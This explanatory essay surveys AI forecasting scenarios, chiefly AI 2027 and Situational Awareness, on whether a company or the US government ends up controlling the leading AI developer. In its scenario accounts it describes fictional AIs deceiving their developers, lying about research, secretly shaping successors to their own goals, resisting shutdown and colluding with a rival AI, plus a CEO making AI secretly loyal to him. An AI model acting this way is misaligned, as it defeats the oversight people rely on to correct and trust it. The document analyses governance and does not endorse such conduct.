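# Company control or state takeover of the leading AI developer in scenarios of advanced AI

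## What does it mean for a company to keep control of the leading AI, or for the state to take it?

Since 2024, researchers and writers have published dated, step-by-step accounts of how very powerful AI might arrive. They write these accounts, usually called scenarios, to forecast, to warn or to recommend. The scenarios differ on how fast the technology moves, whether things end well, and who controls the developer that builds such AI first. In some, a private company and its chief executive keep control. In others, the US government absorbs the developer, and in several the company and the government share power.

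"Getting there" usually means building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can, and then superintelligence, which would be much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The leading developer, or "lab", is the company or project with the most capable AI at a given time.

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, a month-by-month account of a fictional American company named OpenBrain, with two different endings. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's material as a story. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 people. A story this detailed is bound to be wrong somewhere, and the team compares the task to predicting the course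 of a third world war. But writing in such detail keeps them from being vague, because anyone who writes that a company slowed down in October 2027 has to decide who was in the room and who had a vote.

### Why one developer could matter so much

Scenario writers expect control of an AI company to matter to outsiders in a way that control of other technology companies seldom does. Their main reason is that they expect AI systems to take over AI research. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the effect with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. By August 2027 in the scenario, American AI gives a multiplier of 25, and the leading Chinese company is two months behind. Two months at 25 times the old speed contain about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress, so a gap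 that would look trivial today becomes very hard to close. This rapid progress is called an intelligence explosion. Whoever can order the research to stop or continue during those months decides for a great many other people.

Part of this premise now appears in company statements as well as fiction. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. According to their statement, reprinted in Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

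The state gets involved because of AI's military value. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI lab, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon, and that a lead of months could decide a war. He thought it absurd that a government would leave this to a startup, and compared the idea to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. Defence officials in *AI 2027* similarly ask whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". A government that takes this possibility seriously will have trouble treating the developer as an ordinary software firm.

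A less obvious reason is that AI workers weaken a check on chief executives and presidents, who normally need the cooperation of thousands of people, some of whom can refuse. Aschenbrenner suggests that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government without help from the company's employees, because AI would by then have replaced most of them. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that exclusive access to the best AI could help either a head of state or a chief executive seize power. *AI 2040* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, warns that even if AI companies manage to make their systems obedient, a tiny group or a single person could control the world's only superintelligences for some months.

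Employees may keep more leverage than this implies. In *AI 2027*, their protests stop the White House from replacing OpenBrain's chief executive when AI already does most of the company's research.

The question also assumes that the AI obeys somebody and that there is a leading developer worth controlling. If the AI is misaligned, meaning that it has goals other than those its developer intended, a company or government can hold every formal power and control nothing, as happens in one ending of *AI 2027*. In the "Plateau" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, progress stalls in 2026 and small, cheap models that run locally become the norm. Taking over one developer would gain a government rather little in that scenario, though progress in 2026 has not gone that way.

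### Ownership and control

State ownership, the everyday meaning of nationalization, is a poor guide to who makes the decisions about AI. A state can decide very little at a company it owns, as when the US government came to own most of General Motors in 2009 and President Obama said he had no interest in running it. Governments can also have a great deal of control over private companies. Aschenbrenner notes that Boeing, for example, can sell stealth fighters only to the government.

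In 2026, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access any further to Mythos, one of its most capable models. It was apparently concerned about the model's hacking abilities and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both new customers and the government. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* took the request as a sign that the state was now controlling who gets access to a model. The government had become involved in that decision without owning the company.

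Ownership also matters less here than it would for a steelworks because a trained model can be copied. The model consists of weights, a very large file of numbers, and a government with a copy of them and enough chips can run the AI without owning any part of the firm that made it.

Company retention is the branch of a scenario in which the company's leadership keeps the final say over the leading AI. State absorption is the branch in which a government takes the final say, with or without taking ownership. In soft nationalization, government control grows through contracts, orders and oversight, while ownership stays the same. This moves the company from retention towards absorption, but may stop well short of it.

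A reasonable test of control is who prevails when the company and the state disagree. The test is imperfect because companies often give way before a disagreement becomes visible. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders keep the White House informed largely because only the executive branch could still stop them. Aschenbrenner expects the labs to merge "voluntarily", and his quotation marks suggest that they would do so under pressure.

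Between a company that merely obeys the law and a company that the state owns lies a range of arrangements, which can be set out as a ladder:

1. Under ordinary regulation, the state makes rules for all developers and each company decides the rest.
2. Under a defence contract with security conditions, the military buys a company's AI and requires protections in return, such as security clearances for staff.
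3. With officials placed inside the company, government personnel watch or help run some of its work, usually security.
4. On a joint committee, executives and officials make the main decisions together.
5. With forced pooling of computing power, the state makes some developers give up their data centres to another.
6. In a joint venture, private labs, cloud companies and the government build the AI together as a national security project.
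7. Under outright nationalization, the state owns the developer and employs its researchers.

Higher rungs give the state roughly more power, and a government can be on several at once. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, OpenBrain goes from defence contracts to pooled computing power in about a year, without the government having to buy the company. They call the pooling "soft nationalization". It relies on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 US law that lets the President direct private firms for national defence.

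Pooling is a drastic use of state power, yet it can leave a company stronger. In *AI 2027*, the President has most of the computing power of five trailing American companies sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI-relevant computing power rises from 20% to 50%. In Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the President uses the same law to have most of OpenBrain's own computing power sold to a rival whose AI looks more trustworthy. Knowing which rung a scenario is on is therefore not enough to tell who has the final say.

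Some authors use "centralized project" for arrangements near the top of the ladder. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) takes no position on whether such a project is likely or desirable, but warns that a careless and insecure one could damage national security more than the status quo does.

The US government has mostly had little control over AI labs. By 2025 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each signed deals with the Department of Defense, according to Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute. In 2026 the Trump administration discussed a working group of technology executives and officials, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The group would have examined possible oversight procedures, which would have given the government far less control than running a company.

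### The deciding group

Under any arrangement, a few people decide what the leading AI learns to do, when anyone may use it and whose orders it follows. These people are the deciding group. In practice, whether the company keeps control or the state takes it depends on who belongs to this group. Four powers identify its members, and the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, a joint body of OpenBrain executives and government officials, provides an example of each.

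The most visible power is deciding whether to train the next model and whether to deploy, restrict or shut down the current one. In the story's more hopeful ending, the committee narrowly votes, 6–4, to slow down after researchers find signs that OpenBrain's best AI is working against them.

The power to change the Spec is less visible and may matter more. The Spec is the document that sets out the goals and rules an AI should follow, including whose orders it obeys. OpenBrain's Spec is vague about the chain of command, though it seems to put the company's leadership at the top. This vagueness hardly matters for an AI that writes emails, but a superintelligence's Spec comes close to being a constitution, since a person at the top of the chain could order the AI to make its successors secretly loyal to that person. The committee therefore requires all its members to approve any change.

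Control also includes the power to see what the AI does. An executive who can consult a superintelligence in private can use it to outmanoeuvre colleagues. OpenBrain's committee therefore gives all its members, their staff and their AI assistants access to the logs of every conversation with the AI.

The fourth power is appointing or dismissing the people who hold the other powers. Someone who can remove members of a committee can often get the votes they want while holding few themselves. Before the employees protest, the White House comes close to using this power on OpenBrain's chief executive. Aschenbrenner suggests an outside check, with the Senate confirming the key officials of a government project.

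Different people can hold these powers, and someone who holds them formally may not hold them in practice. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) describes a scenario in which the government sets up an Oversight Committee, with proper votes, after the chief executive has already made the AI secretly loyal to himself. Someone who looked only at the organisation chart would classify this as shared control.

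### The main scenarios

Some of these texts mainly predict and others mainly recommend, and readers often confuse the two. Kokotajlo and colleagues present *AI 2027* as a forecast that they hope does not come true, and they do not recommend even its better ending. In *AI 2040*, which shares several authors with *AI 2027*, they recommend government policies and predict their effects. Aschenbrenner expects a government-led AGI effort, which he calls The Project, by 2027 or 2028. He says that his main claim is descriptive, but he also calls The Project the only sane option, so he is at least partly arguing for what he forecasts.

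The two remaining scenarios are closer to experiments with the assumptions. Kastner presents his as one of a few plausible stories that seem to him about equally likely. The team he worked with estimated a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming the AI itself does not take over. Veld keeps the dates of *AI 2027* but makes two main changes: OpenBrain's American rivals are only a month behind, and the company's misaligned AI resists being shut down.

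| Scenario | Author and date | Forecast or recommendation | Who ends up in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Forecast, with an argument in favour | The US government, with merged private labs |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | Forecast | No human: a misaligned AI |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | Forecast of a more hopeful path | A committee of executives and officials |
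| *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* | Kastner, October 2025 | Warning | One chief executive, behind a formal committee |
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | Veld, 2026 | Exploration of changed assumptions | A US committee of officials and executives by November 2027; later a superintelligence that enforces a treaty |
| *AI 2040* | Kokotajlo and colleagues, July 2026 | Recommendation | Many companies in several countries, under a US–China deal |

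All of these except *Situational Awareness* came from one small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, and Kastner and Veld both built directly on *AI 2027*. When several of them include an oversight committee or the Defense Production Act, that agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their authors had worked separately.

Outright nationalization, the top of the ladder, also gets little attention in these scenarios. Aschenbrenner allows for it but expects something more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. In the comments on *AI 2040*, a reader, Csaba Tóth, complained that it had left out a US government takeover of the AI companies. He doubted that a government frightened enough of superintelligence to make a deal with China would leave the technology in private hands.

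## Why does Situational Awareness expect a government project?

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is the only one of these scenarios that puts the US government in charge. The fourth chapter of this book-length series of essays explains why he expects a government project, which he calls The Project. He makes a causal argument, though parts of the chapter read like prophecy, and some steps of the argument are much stronger than others.

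### From better models to The Project

Aschenbrenner expects officials to act on what they have seen a model do rather than on a forecast, since hardly anyone acts on an extrapolated curve. He expected the next shocking jumps around 2025 or 2026, when AI would bring big tech companies more than $100 billion a year and beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents would start to automate software engineering and other office work. This part of the argument has held up fairly well. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a New Yorker profile that credits Aschenbrenner with foreseeing both the spending and the PhD-level ability.

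*Situational Awareness* predicts that as the models improve, scientists and executives will come to agree that AGI is close, and officials will follow. It compares this to physics around 1940, when many physicists dismissed the atomic bomb as a remote possibility until experimental results changed their minds. The government acted once most of them were convinced.

Even if people agree that AGI is close, the result could be little more than a stock market boom, so the next step in the scenario is an event that frightens officials. Perhaps an AI helps a novice make a biological weapon, or hacks critical systems by itself, and officials start to see AI as a weapon rather than a product. By then, China has probably begun a large AGI effort. Somebody may also discover that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading American labs. Aschenbrenner thinks this discovery is fairly likely to be a major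 part of the final trigger for a government project, because every senator and security official would suddenly have a strong opinion.

*Situational Awareness* expects the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, with officials asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI, named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In its timeline, the Project starts between late 2026 and 2028, the intelligence explosion follows in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence arrives by 2030. Aschenbrenner has since brought the date for superintelligence forward to 2028, in a letter to his hedge fund's investors, as Dina (2026) reported in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*.

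Situational Awareness calls this an extremely abbreviated account, and the frightening demonstration and the spy scandal are examples more than requirements. The chain of five or six events is also less fragile than it might seem, because the abilities that persuade scientists also make a frightening demonstration more likely. The last step is the weakest, because a frightened government could regulate the labs, slow them down or negotiate with China without starting a project. Much of the chapter is an attempt to rule out such alternatives.

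### The form he expects

Aschenbrenner thinks outright nationalization is possible but expects "a more suave orchestration". The big cloud companies, the labs and the government would set up a joint venture through defence contracts or something similar. It would operate as a national security project even if the companies stayed nominally private. The labs would agree to merge, much as they made "voluntary" commitments to the White House in 2023. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the partners would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster in record time.

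In a June 2024 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Leopold Aschenbrenner chose a more recent model, Operation Warp Speed. Through that programme, the US government backed companies developing Covid vaccines. Under this model, the companies that would have built the AI anyway would still build it, either under contract or because the government had used the Defense Production Act to claim their computing power.

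Situational Awareness notes that this arrangement would give private companies a remarkably large role by the standards of weapons of mass destruction. Companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one. Situational Awareness also expects the companies to return to civilian products once the most dangerous period is over, much as Boeing used what it had learned from bombers to build the 707.

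Patel doubted that merging the labs would speed anything up. At least three companies would bring their own teams and complicated research processes, and someone would have to decide when to take a risk on the settings for an enormous training run. Aschenbrenner replied that Google's merger of its two AI groups, Brain and DeepMind, was messy but produced good results. As Patel pointed out, those groups already belonged to the same company and merged at a much earlier stage. A merged lab could spend months just reconciling its code, and Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive.

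A second difficulty is that the forecast could cover very different arrangements. If The Project includes any arrangement in which intelligence agencies run security for the labs, the forecast is fairly likely to come true, but a company could still decide what to train and when to release it. If it means that the government prevails when it and a company disagree, the forecast is a much stronger claim. In the interview, Aschenbrenner said that he and Patel were really debating the form of government involvement. That is true, but the form determines whether the company keeps control or the state takes over.

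### Why he thinks companies cannot stay in charge

Aschenbrenner's main reason for expecting a government project is the need for security against foreign spies. He wants to protect the model's weights and what he calls algorithmic secrets, the research findings that let a lab get more out of the same chips. He thinks these secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. The scenario that worries him most is that China steals the weights of an AI able to do AI research just before the intelligence explosion. China could then start its own explosion, even from far behind, and the United States would lose its lead and any time to make the technology safe.

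Aschenbrenner did not think the labs were close to preventing the theft of their model weights. In 2024, Google DeepMind, which he guessed had the best security of any lab, rated itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 offers some chance against the most capable states. A security expert told him that even after a private crash programme, China would probably still get the weights if it made them its top priority, and that reducing the probability to single digits would more or less take a government project. The argument relies rather heavily on this estimate, which comes from one unnamed person.

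The measures he lists would change what it is like to work at an AI company:

- data centres with no connection to outside networks and the physical protection of a military base
- researchers who work in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave
- approval from several people before anyone can run any code
- continual test attacks by the National Security Agency or a similar body

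A company could copy some of the government's security measures, but it cannot threaten people with prison for leaking secrets. It also has a commercial reason not to try, because a lab that accepts a 10% slowdown for security may lose to a rival that does not. For the country, keeping 90% of its research speed and all its secrets is better than going at full speed and leaking everything. Economists call this a commons problem, and it is a good reason for the state to set rules that bind every lab.

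Security is a weaker reason for the state to run the AI companies than to help protect them. Aschenbrenner thinks private companies could probably resist ordinary economic espionage, and he cites trading firms that protect secrets a competitor could learn in an hour's conversation. He thinks the government becomes necessary once China makes an all-out effort. Even then, officials could guard the data centres without deciding what goes on inside them. Patel proposed something like this, with several competing companies, government help on security, and a talk with the national security adviser before each big training run. A government project would not automatically be secure, either. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) supports Aschenbrenner's point by describing the leading labs as almost certainly penetrated by China, but it also warns that a national project would be hard to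 set up and secure.

Aschenbrenner's next reason is commercial racing. If several labs are close together, each may rush through the intelligence explosion for fear that another will get there first. He wants the United States to be able to give up some of its lead, for instance to give safety researchers several extra months, but a lab that did this alone might be overtaken by a competitor. The labs therefore have to coordinate. They could do that under regulation, but he thinks regulation would be too slow in a year when the situation changes every week.

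Aschenbrenner gives an example of the decisions such a year would bring. Safety tests on the current AI look ambiguous, and delaying the next training run by three months would help clarify them. Then an intelligence report comes in that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Somebody has to decide whether to delay without knowing how dangerous the AI is or how reliable the report is. Aschenbrenner compares this to fighting a war and wants a government chain of command to handle it. Separately, he thinks government command would be more legitimate. But he is not confident that a government project would make such choices competently either.

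These reasons support different degrees of state control. The fear of spies supports putting officials inside the companies, and the fear of racing supports making the companies coordinate. Only the argument about hard choices calls for the government to have the final say, and there Situational Awareness mostly claims that startups would be worse.

### Covid and the atomic bomb

Aschenbrenner expects a government that was doing very little in 2024 to do a great deal by 2028, because governments have changed course this abruptly before. In late February 2020 he despaired about Covid, because he could see its exponential growth and hardly anyone in power took it seriously. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He told Patel that he had foreseen the epidemic but not the reaction, and he does not want to repeat that mistake with AI.

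The atomic bomb effort started even more slowly. In 1939 Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, and the government formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium. Enrico Fermi, whose experiments were central to the work, waited months for $6,000, about $135,000 in today's money. Szilard believed that government delays set the project back by at least a year. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, and the American committee ignored its report for months. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

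These stories are good evidence that Washington can be slow and still act eventually, but much weaker evidence that it must act. Aschenbrenner picked two cases in which the government eventually responded on an enormous scale, and we cannot learn from them how often governments see a danger coming and never do much about it.

The bomb also differs from AI in that no company in 1941 was selling early versions of it to millions of customers, so the government could build a new industry without taking one over. AI companies already have the researchers, the chips and a great deal of money. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, the Manhattan Project at its peak cost 0.4% of GDP, which today would be about $100 billion, roughly the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a single data-centre programme. When Patel raised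 the point about private capital, Aschenbrenner replied that companies could perhaps build a trillion-dollar cluster by themselves, but that it would be hard and the government could get it done faster. On this account, public money would be useful to The Project but not necessary.

Covid is also an awkward precedent for a government project, because in Operation Warp Speed, the model Aschenbrenner himself preferred, the state paid for the vaccines and the vaccine makers kept control of their firms. Patel thought the rest of the government's response had been a mess and that Warp Speed had worked because private companies led it. Aschenbrenner credited the government's advance purchase commitments with part of that success but did not deny that companies had led.

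Aschenbrenner's confidence varies a good deal. He calls The Project "inevitable" in a heading of Situational Awareness. In the closing chapter, he describes the whole series as the single most likely scenario and expects to have got important parts wrong. In his interview with Patel, he called a government project only "reasonably likely" and underrated. He also conceded that the government would have had more room to stay out if AGI had emerged in 2005, when the United States had no serious rival. His prediction therefore depends on rivalry with other powers as well as on the technology.

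The argument for expecting a government project is strongest if a company clearly has superintelligence. Patel asked AI policy people in Washington about nationalization, and they told him that it is very hard to do and that the law limits it. When he asked whether those limits would hold for superintelligence, they guessed that the government would nationalize it. If a company plainly had superintelligence tomorrow, it is hard to imagine the White House leaving it alone. Most of the uncertainty is about what happens before anyone can be sure that a company has it.

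### What he leaves open

*Situational Awareness* leaves open when the government will step in. Officials might understand the situation two years before the intelligence explosion or only in the middle of it. Aschenbrenner would prefer the former, because securing the labs and building a working merged team would take about two years. If the government arrived at the last minute, spies would already have the weights. He told Patel he expected it to go like Covid, when the response came "kind of too late".

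He also does not know which allies will join. He would like a small group of democracies to develop superintelligence together, including Britain because of DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea because of their place in the chip supply chain. His model is the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. A wider group of countries, including dictatorships, would get peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules.

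The main concern in Situational Awareness is competence. It says that almost nobody has worked out how to organise The Project or what its checks and balances would be, and that nearly all other arguments about AI governance are a sideshow by comparison. Yet it calls The Project the only sane option, on the grounds that the alternatives are worse. This is an odd position, because it means recommending an institution that nobody has designed.

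### Does the forecast help to cause the project?

Critics have objected that a prediction like this can help make itself true. Their term for the process is securitization, which *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) defines for AI as framing the technology as a security issue that justifies exceptional political and regulatory treatment. In this theory, a danger becomes a security issue partly because people with authority persuade others to treat it as one. For example, air pollution from a foreign power plant may kill as many people as a foreign missile, but only the missile is likely to start a war.

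Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, applied this to the essay within weeks of its publication. The critique draws on Nathan Sears, who studied how states dealt with possible threats to all of humanity in the twentieth century. Sears argued that states tended to fail when they saw a threat as one to national survival, and did better when they saw it as a danger to everyone. For example, the great powers failed to agree on international control of atomic energy after the Second World War, but cooperated over the ozone hole. Deogin counts 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's text and six of "humanity".

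The critique most weakens Aschenbrenner's hope of using the lead to work on safety. Once officials believe they are in a race for survival, they may keep racing after they have won, just as the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed. A government that built The Project to beat China might be the organisation least willing to give safety researchers six more months. Rivals would react too. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the mere possibility that whoever gets superintelligence first could take over the world risks setting off an arms race.

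People in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and *America's Superintelligence Project* credits the essay with taking the idea into the mainstream. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended such a programme to Congress, but *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) found that the recommendation had not yet had much influence on military and industrial policy. The essay therefore affected how people talked, but its effect on what the government did remains an open question. Deogin also argued that without the language of national survival, the enormous cost of AGI would make The Project unlikely and a pause easier. That argument looks weaker than it did in 2024, because private companies have since shown they are willing to spend on a Manhattan Project scale.

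It is hard to fully accept Aschenbrenner's defence that his main claim is descriptive. He writes that if a government project is coming anyway, earlier seems better, which gives even readers who would prefer no project a reason to help start one. He also knows that his words can have effects. He told Patel that he probably would not be talking about lab security if the labs could already resist ordinary economic espionage, because he would not want to "wake up" the Chinese Communist Party any further. Still, a forecast lets people prepare, and a government that improvised The Project in a panic would probably do it worse than one that had read his forecast.

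Talk of national security doesn't always lead towards state control either. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) argues that Silicon Valley uses the story of a race with China to resist attempts to limit its power. A president who believes Aschenbrenner about China might take over the labs, or decide that the quickest way to win is to leave them alone.

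## How does the government gain a share of control in AI 2027?

In *AI 2027*, the President decides in February 2027 against nationalizing OpenBrain, the leading developer. For most of the year, officials instead get what they want from the company by adding terms to a defence contract. In one of the two endings, by November the President oversees a project that has absorbed its five main American competitors. Congress has little to do with this, and the government never buys OpenBrain.

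In late 2026, the Department of Defense starts contracting directly with OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research. The company announces the deal quietly, and military bureaucracy slows the work. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose a specific type of contract to make the scenario concrete, and say in their notes that they are not at all confident in that choice. But as a customer, the department can ask OpenBrain for more each time something goes wrong.

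China goes much further. In mid-2026 its leader starts to nationalize AI research, and over the next year the best Chinese researchers merge into a group led by DeepCent, the fictional leading Chinese company. *AI 2027* therefore includes a case of full state absorption, and China stays behind the United States. This is only weak evidence against nationalization, because China's main problem in the story is a shortage of chips, and centralization is its one advantage.

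### The golden goose

The government is well informed about OpenBrain's AI some time before it has any control. By January 2027, about 200 people at OpenBrain know what its new model, Agent-2, can do. According to the notes, so do 50 government officials, 15 of them from the White House.

OpenBrain has reason to be open with the White House, both because it fears being stopped and because a friendly administration can cut red tape, help with security, override state laws and perhaps slow down competitors. In February the company presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the Department of Defense, whose officials care most about its hacking ability. AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities.

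Somebody then suggests nationalizing OpenBrain. Other cabinet officials think it is too early, and a staffer writes the President a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization. The President defers to his advisers, who are tech industry leaders. They tell him that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he only adds some security requirements to the contract.

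*AI 2027* doesn't elaborate on this argument. Presumably the advisers mean that OpenBrain is fast because it has excellent people who can make decisions quickly, and that a government takeover would drive those people away and slow down decisions. That worry is reasonable in February, but it gets weaker every month as AI does more of the research. By June, OpenBrain's algorithms are improving ten times as fast as they would without AI, and removing every human researcher would only halve the pace. The advisers also have an obvious interest in the answer, since a president who nationalizes one tech company might go on to nationalize theirs. Yet nobody in the White House seems to reopen the question once OpenBrain's progress comes mostly from AI rather than from its staff.

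The extra security requirements come too late, and Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights. OpenBrain tells the White House, which adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The President also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage.

Aschenbrenner thought a spy scandal of this kind would probably help trigger a government project. In *AI 2027*, the same event brings in guards to prevent another theft, but OpenBrain's executives still decide what to train and when to release it.

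### Clearances, wiretaps and a plan for the rivals

In May the President and his advisers see an early version of the next model, Agent-3. They agree that AGI is probably imminent but disagree about what this implies, and for now they focus on security. OpenBrain's researchers still work in an ordinary San Francisco office, and they go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. The contract now requires everyone who works on the models to get a security clearance within two months.

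Most employees get their clearances quickly. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people who sympathize with AI safety lose their roles or their jobs, the last group because they might become whistleblowers. The clearance rule thus gives the government some say over who works at the company, and it removes several of the people most likely to object to what the company is doing. The rule doesn't work very well as security, since one spy stays in place until August, when the government catches him by wiretapping employees, and somebody still blows the whistle in October.

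In AI 2027, only the American executive branch gains a share of control. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them, but it counts only public release as deployment, so the British government still doesn't know about its unreleased models.

In return for letting officials into the company, OpenBrain gets protection from the rest of the government. In July its American rivals see that they are falling behind and push for immediate regulation to slow it down, but they are too late because OpenBrain has enough support from the President to prevent it.

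In August the White House finally takes in how fast things are moving. The President, who is used to people flattering him and then betraying him, worries that the AIs could be doing the same. He gets reassurances from OpenBrain, and his officials prepare for several emergencies:

- If America's lead is in danger, the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain.
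- As a last resort, the Pentagon would attack Chinese data centres.
- If an AI goes rogue, OpenBrain and the government would use an emergency shutdown system. Only a small group works on this plan, because most officials think it unlikely that they will need it.

In the first plan, the officials seem to apply the golden goose argument only to OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in a note that the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the other chief executives resisted. They suggest that the government might buy off the executives by bringing them into the project.

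### The memo and the committee

In September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and the safety team asks the company to stop using it until they understand what is going on. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. The decision is still OpenBrain's at this point, and the company keeps using Agent-4.

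In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign allies discover that the Americans have been showing them obsolete models, and 20% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. The White House was already nervous because it had repeatedly misjudged the speed of progress over the past year. It fears Agent-4, job losses, and OpenBrain itself, a private company whose aims may differ from those of the United States.

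Officials respond by amending the 2026 contract again to create the joint Oversight Committee. The company agrees because its leaders want to stay on good terms with the President. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but drops the idea after intense protests by employees.

The protests' success is a little surprising, since OpenBrain's human staff can barely follow the research by this point. Perhaps the White House doesn't want the few people who understand Agent-4 to walk out in the same month that the public learns about it. The government gets its committee but not its choice of chief executive, so neither side clearly wins.

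The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive, and that slowing down would give away America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive, who very much wants to keep his job, pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while the company continues at almost full speed. This appeals to the committee, which is afraid of both stopping and continuing.

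The government officials are a weaker check on the executives than we might expect, because few of them have a different interest in the outcome. According to AI 2027's own summary, the OpenBrain leaders and senior defence officials who make the decision would all lose a lot of power by slowing down.

### The race ending

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of following the Spec.

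The committee is delighted with Agent-5's abilities and gives it more autonomy in November. China, now three months behind and afraid of its own AI, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans want to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders argue that the President shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

By December, Agent-5 is advising cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress, and most of them talk to it for hours every day. *AI 2027* describes that month as probably the last in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. In 2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. The American and Chinese militaries, each afraid of the other, hand over more and more to their AIs.

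In 2029 the two countries sign a peace deal and replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, which is supposed to help both nations flourish. The deal is actually a compromise between the two misaligned AIs, and in 2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The government keeps its powers in this ending. The committee still exists, and officials still give approvals. If anything, the close relationship between OpenBrain and the state makes matters worse, because it gives a misaligned AI quick access to the military and the cabinet. A government less close to OpenBrain might have taken longer to trust the AI.

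### The slowdown ending

In the second ending the committee also votes 6–4, this time to slow down and reassess. If the same ten people vote in both endings, two changed votes decide whether humanity survives. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say how the officials voted either time, so we can't tell whether the push for caution came from the state or the company. They attribute the result to public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment.

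OpenBrain at first restricts Agent-4 without shutting it down. The company brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much AI safety expertise, and they establish that Agent-4 has been lying about its research. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. This makes OpenBrain safer, but Safer-1 speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, so the company is losing its lead over DeepCent.

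The White House therefore turns to its August plan. The President negotiates with the heads of the other American AI companies, who want to keep their power and have a low opinion of OpenBrain's safety record. They agree to support a "soft nationalization" in return for concessions, including places in the project. The President then uses the Defense Production Act to more or less shut down the AGI projects of the five leading competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. According to *AI 2027*, this is possible only because the executives cooperate by not suing and by accepting token payments for computing power worth vastly more.

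In AI 2027, OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. American companies have about 70% in total, but the other 20 percentage points are scattered among small clusters, busy with critical work or too hard to secure.

The result is difficult to place on the scale from regulation to nationalization. Five companies lose their independence, but their chief executives gain a share in a much more powerful project. OpenBrain's leaders have to share control, but the project is now far larger. The President oversees the arrangement, and executives and officials balance each other's power within it. Everyone who could have blocked the deal benefits from it. The public, which mostly dislikes OpenBrain, is not represented.

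Later events suggest the President has the larger share of control. In February 2028, the newest AI presents three options: hold back and let China get ahead, race for a decisive advantage, or make a deal. The President consults his advisers and the committee, then chooses to race, and superintelligence arrives in April.

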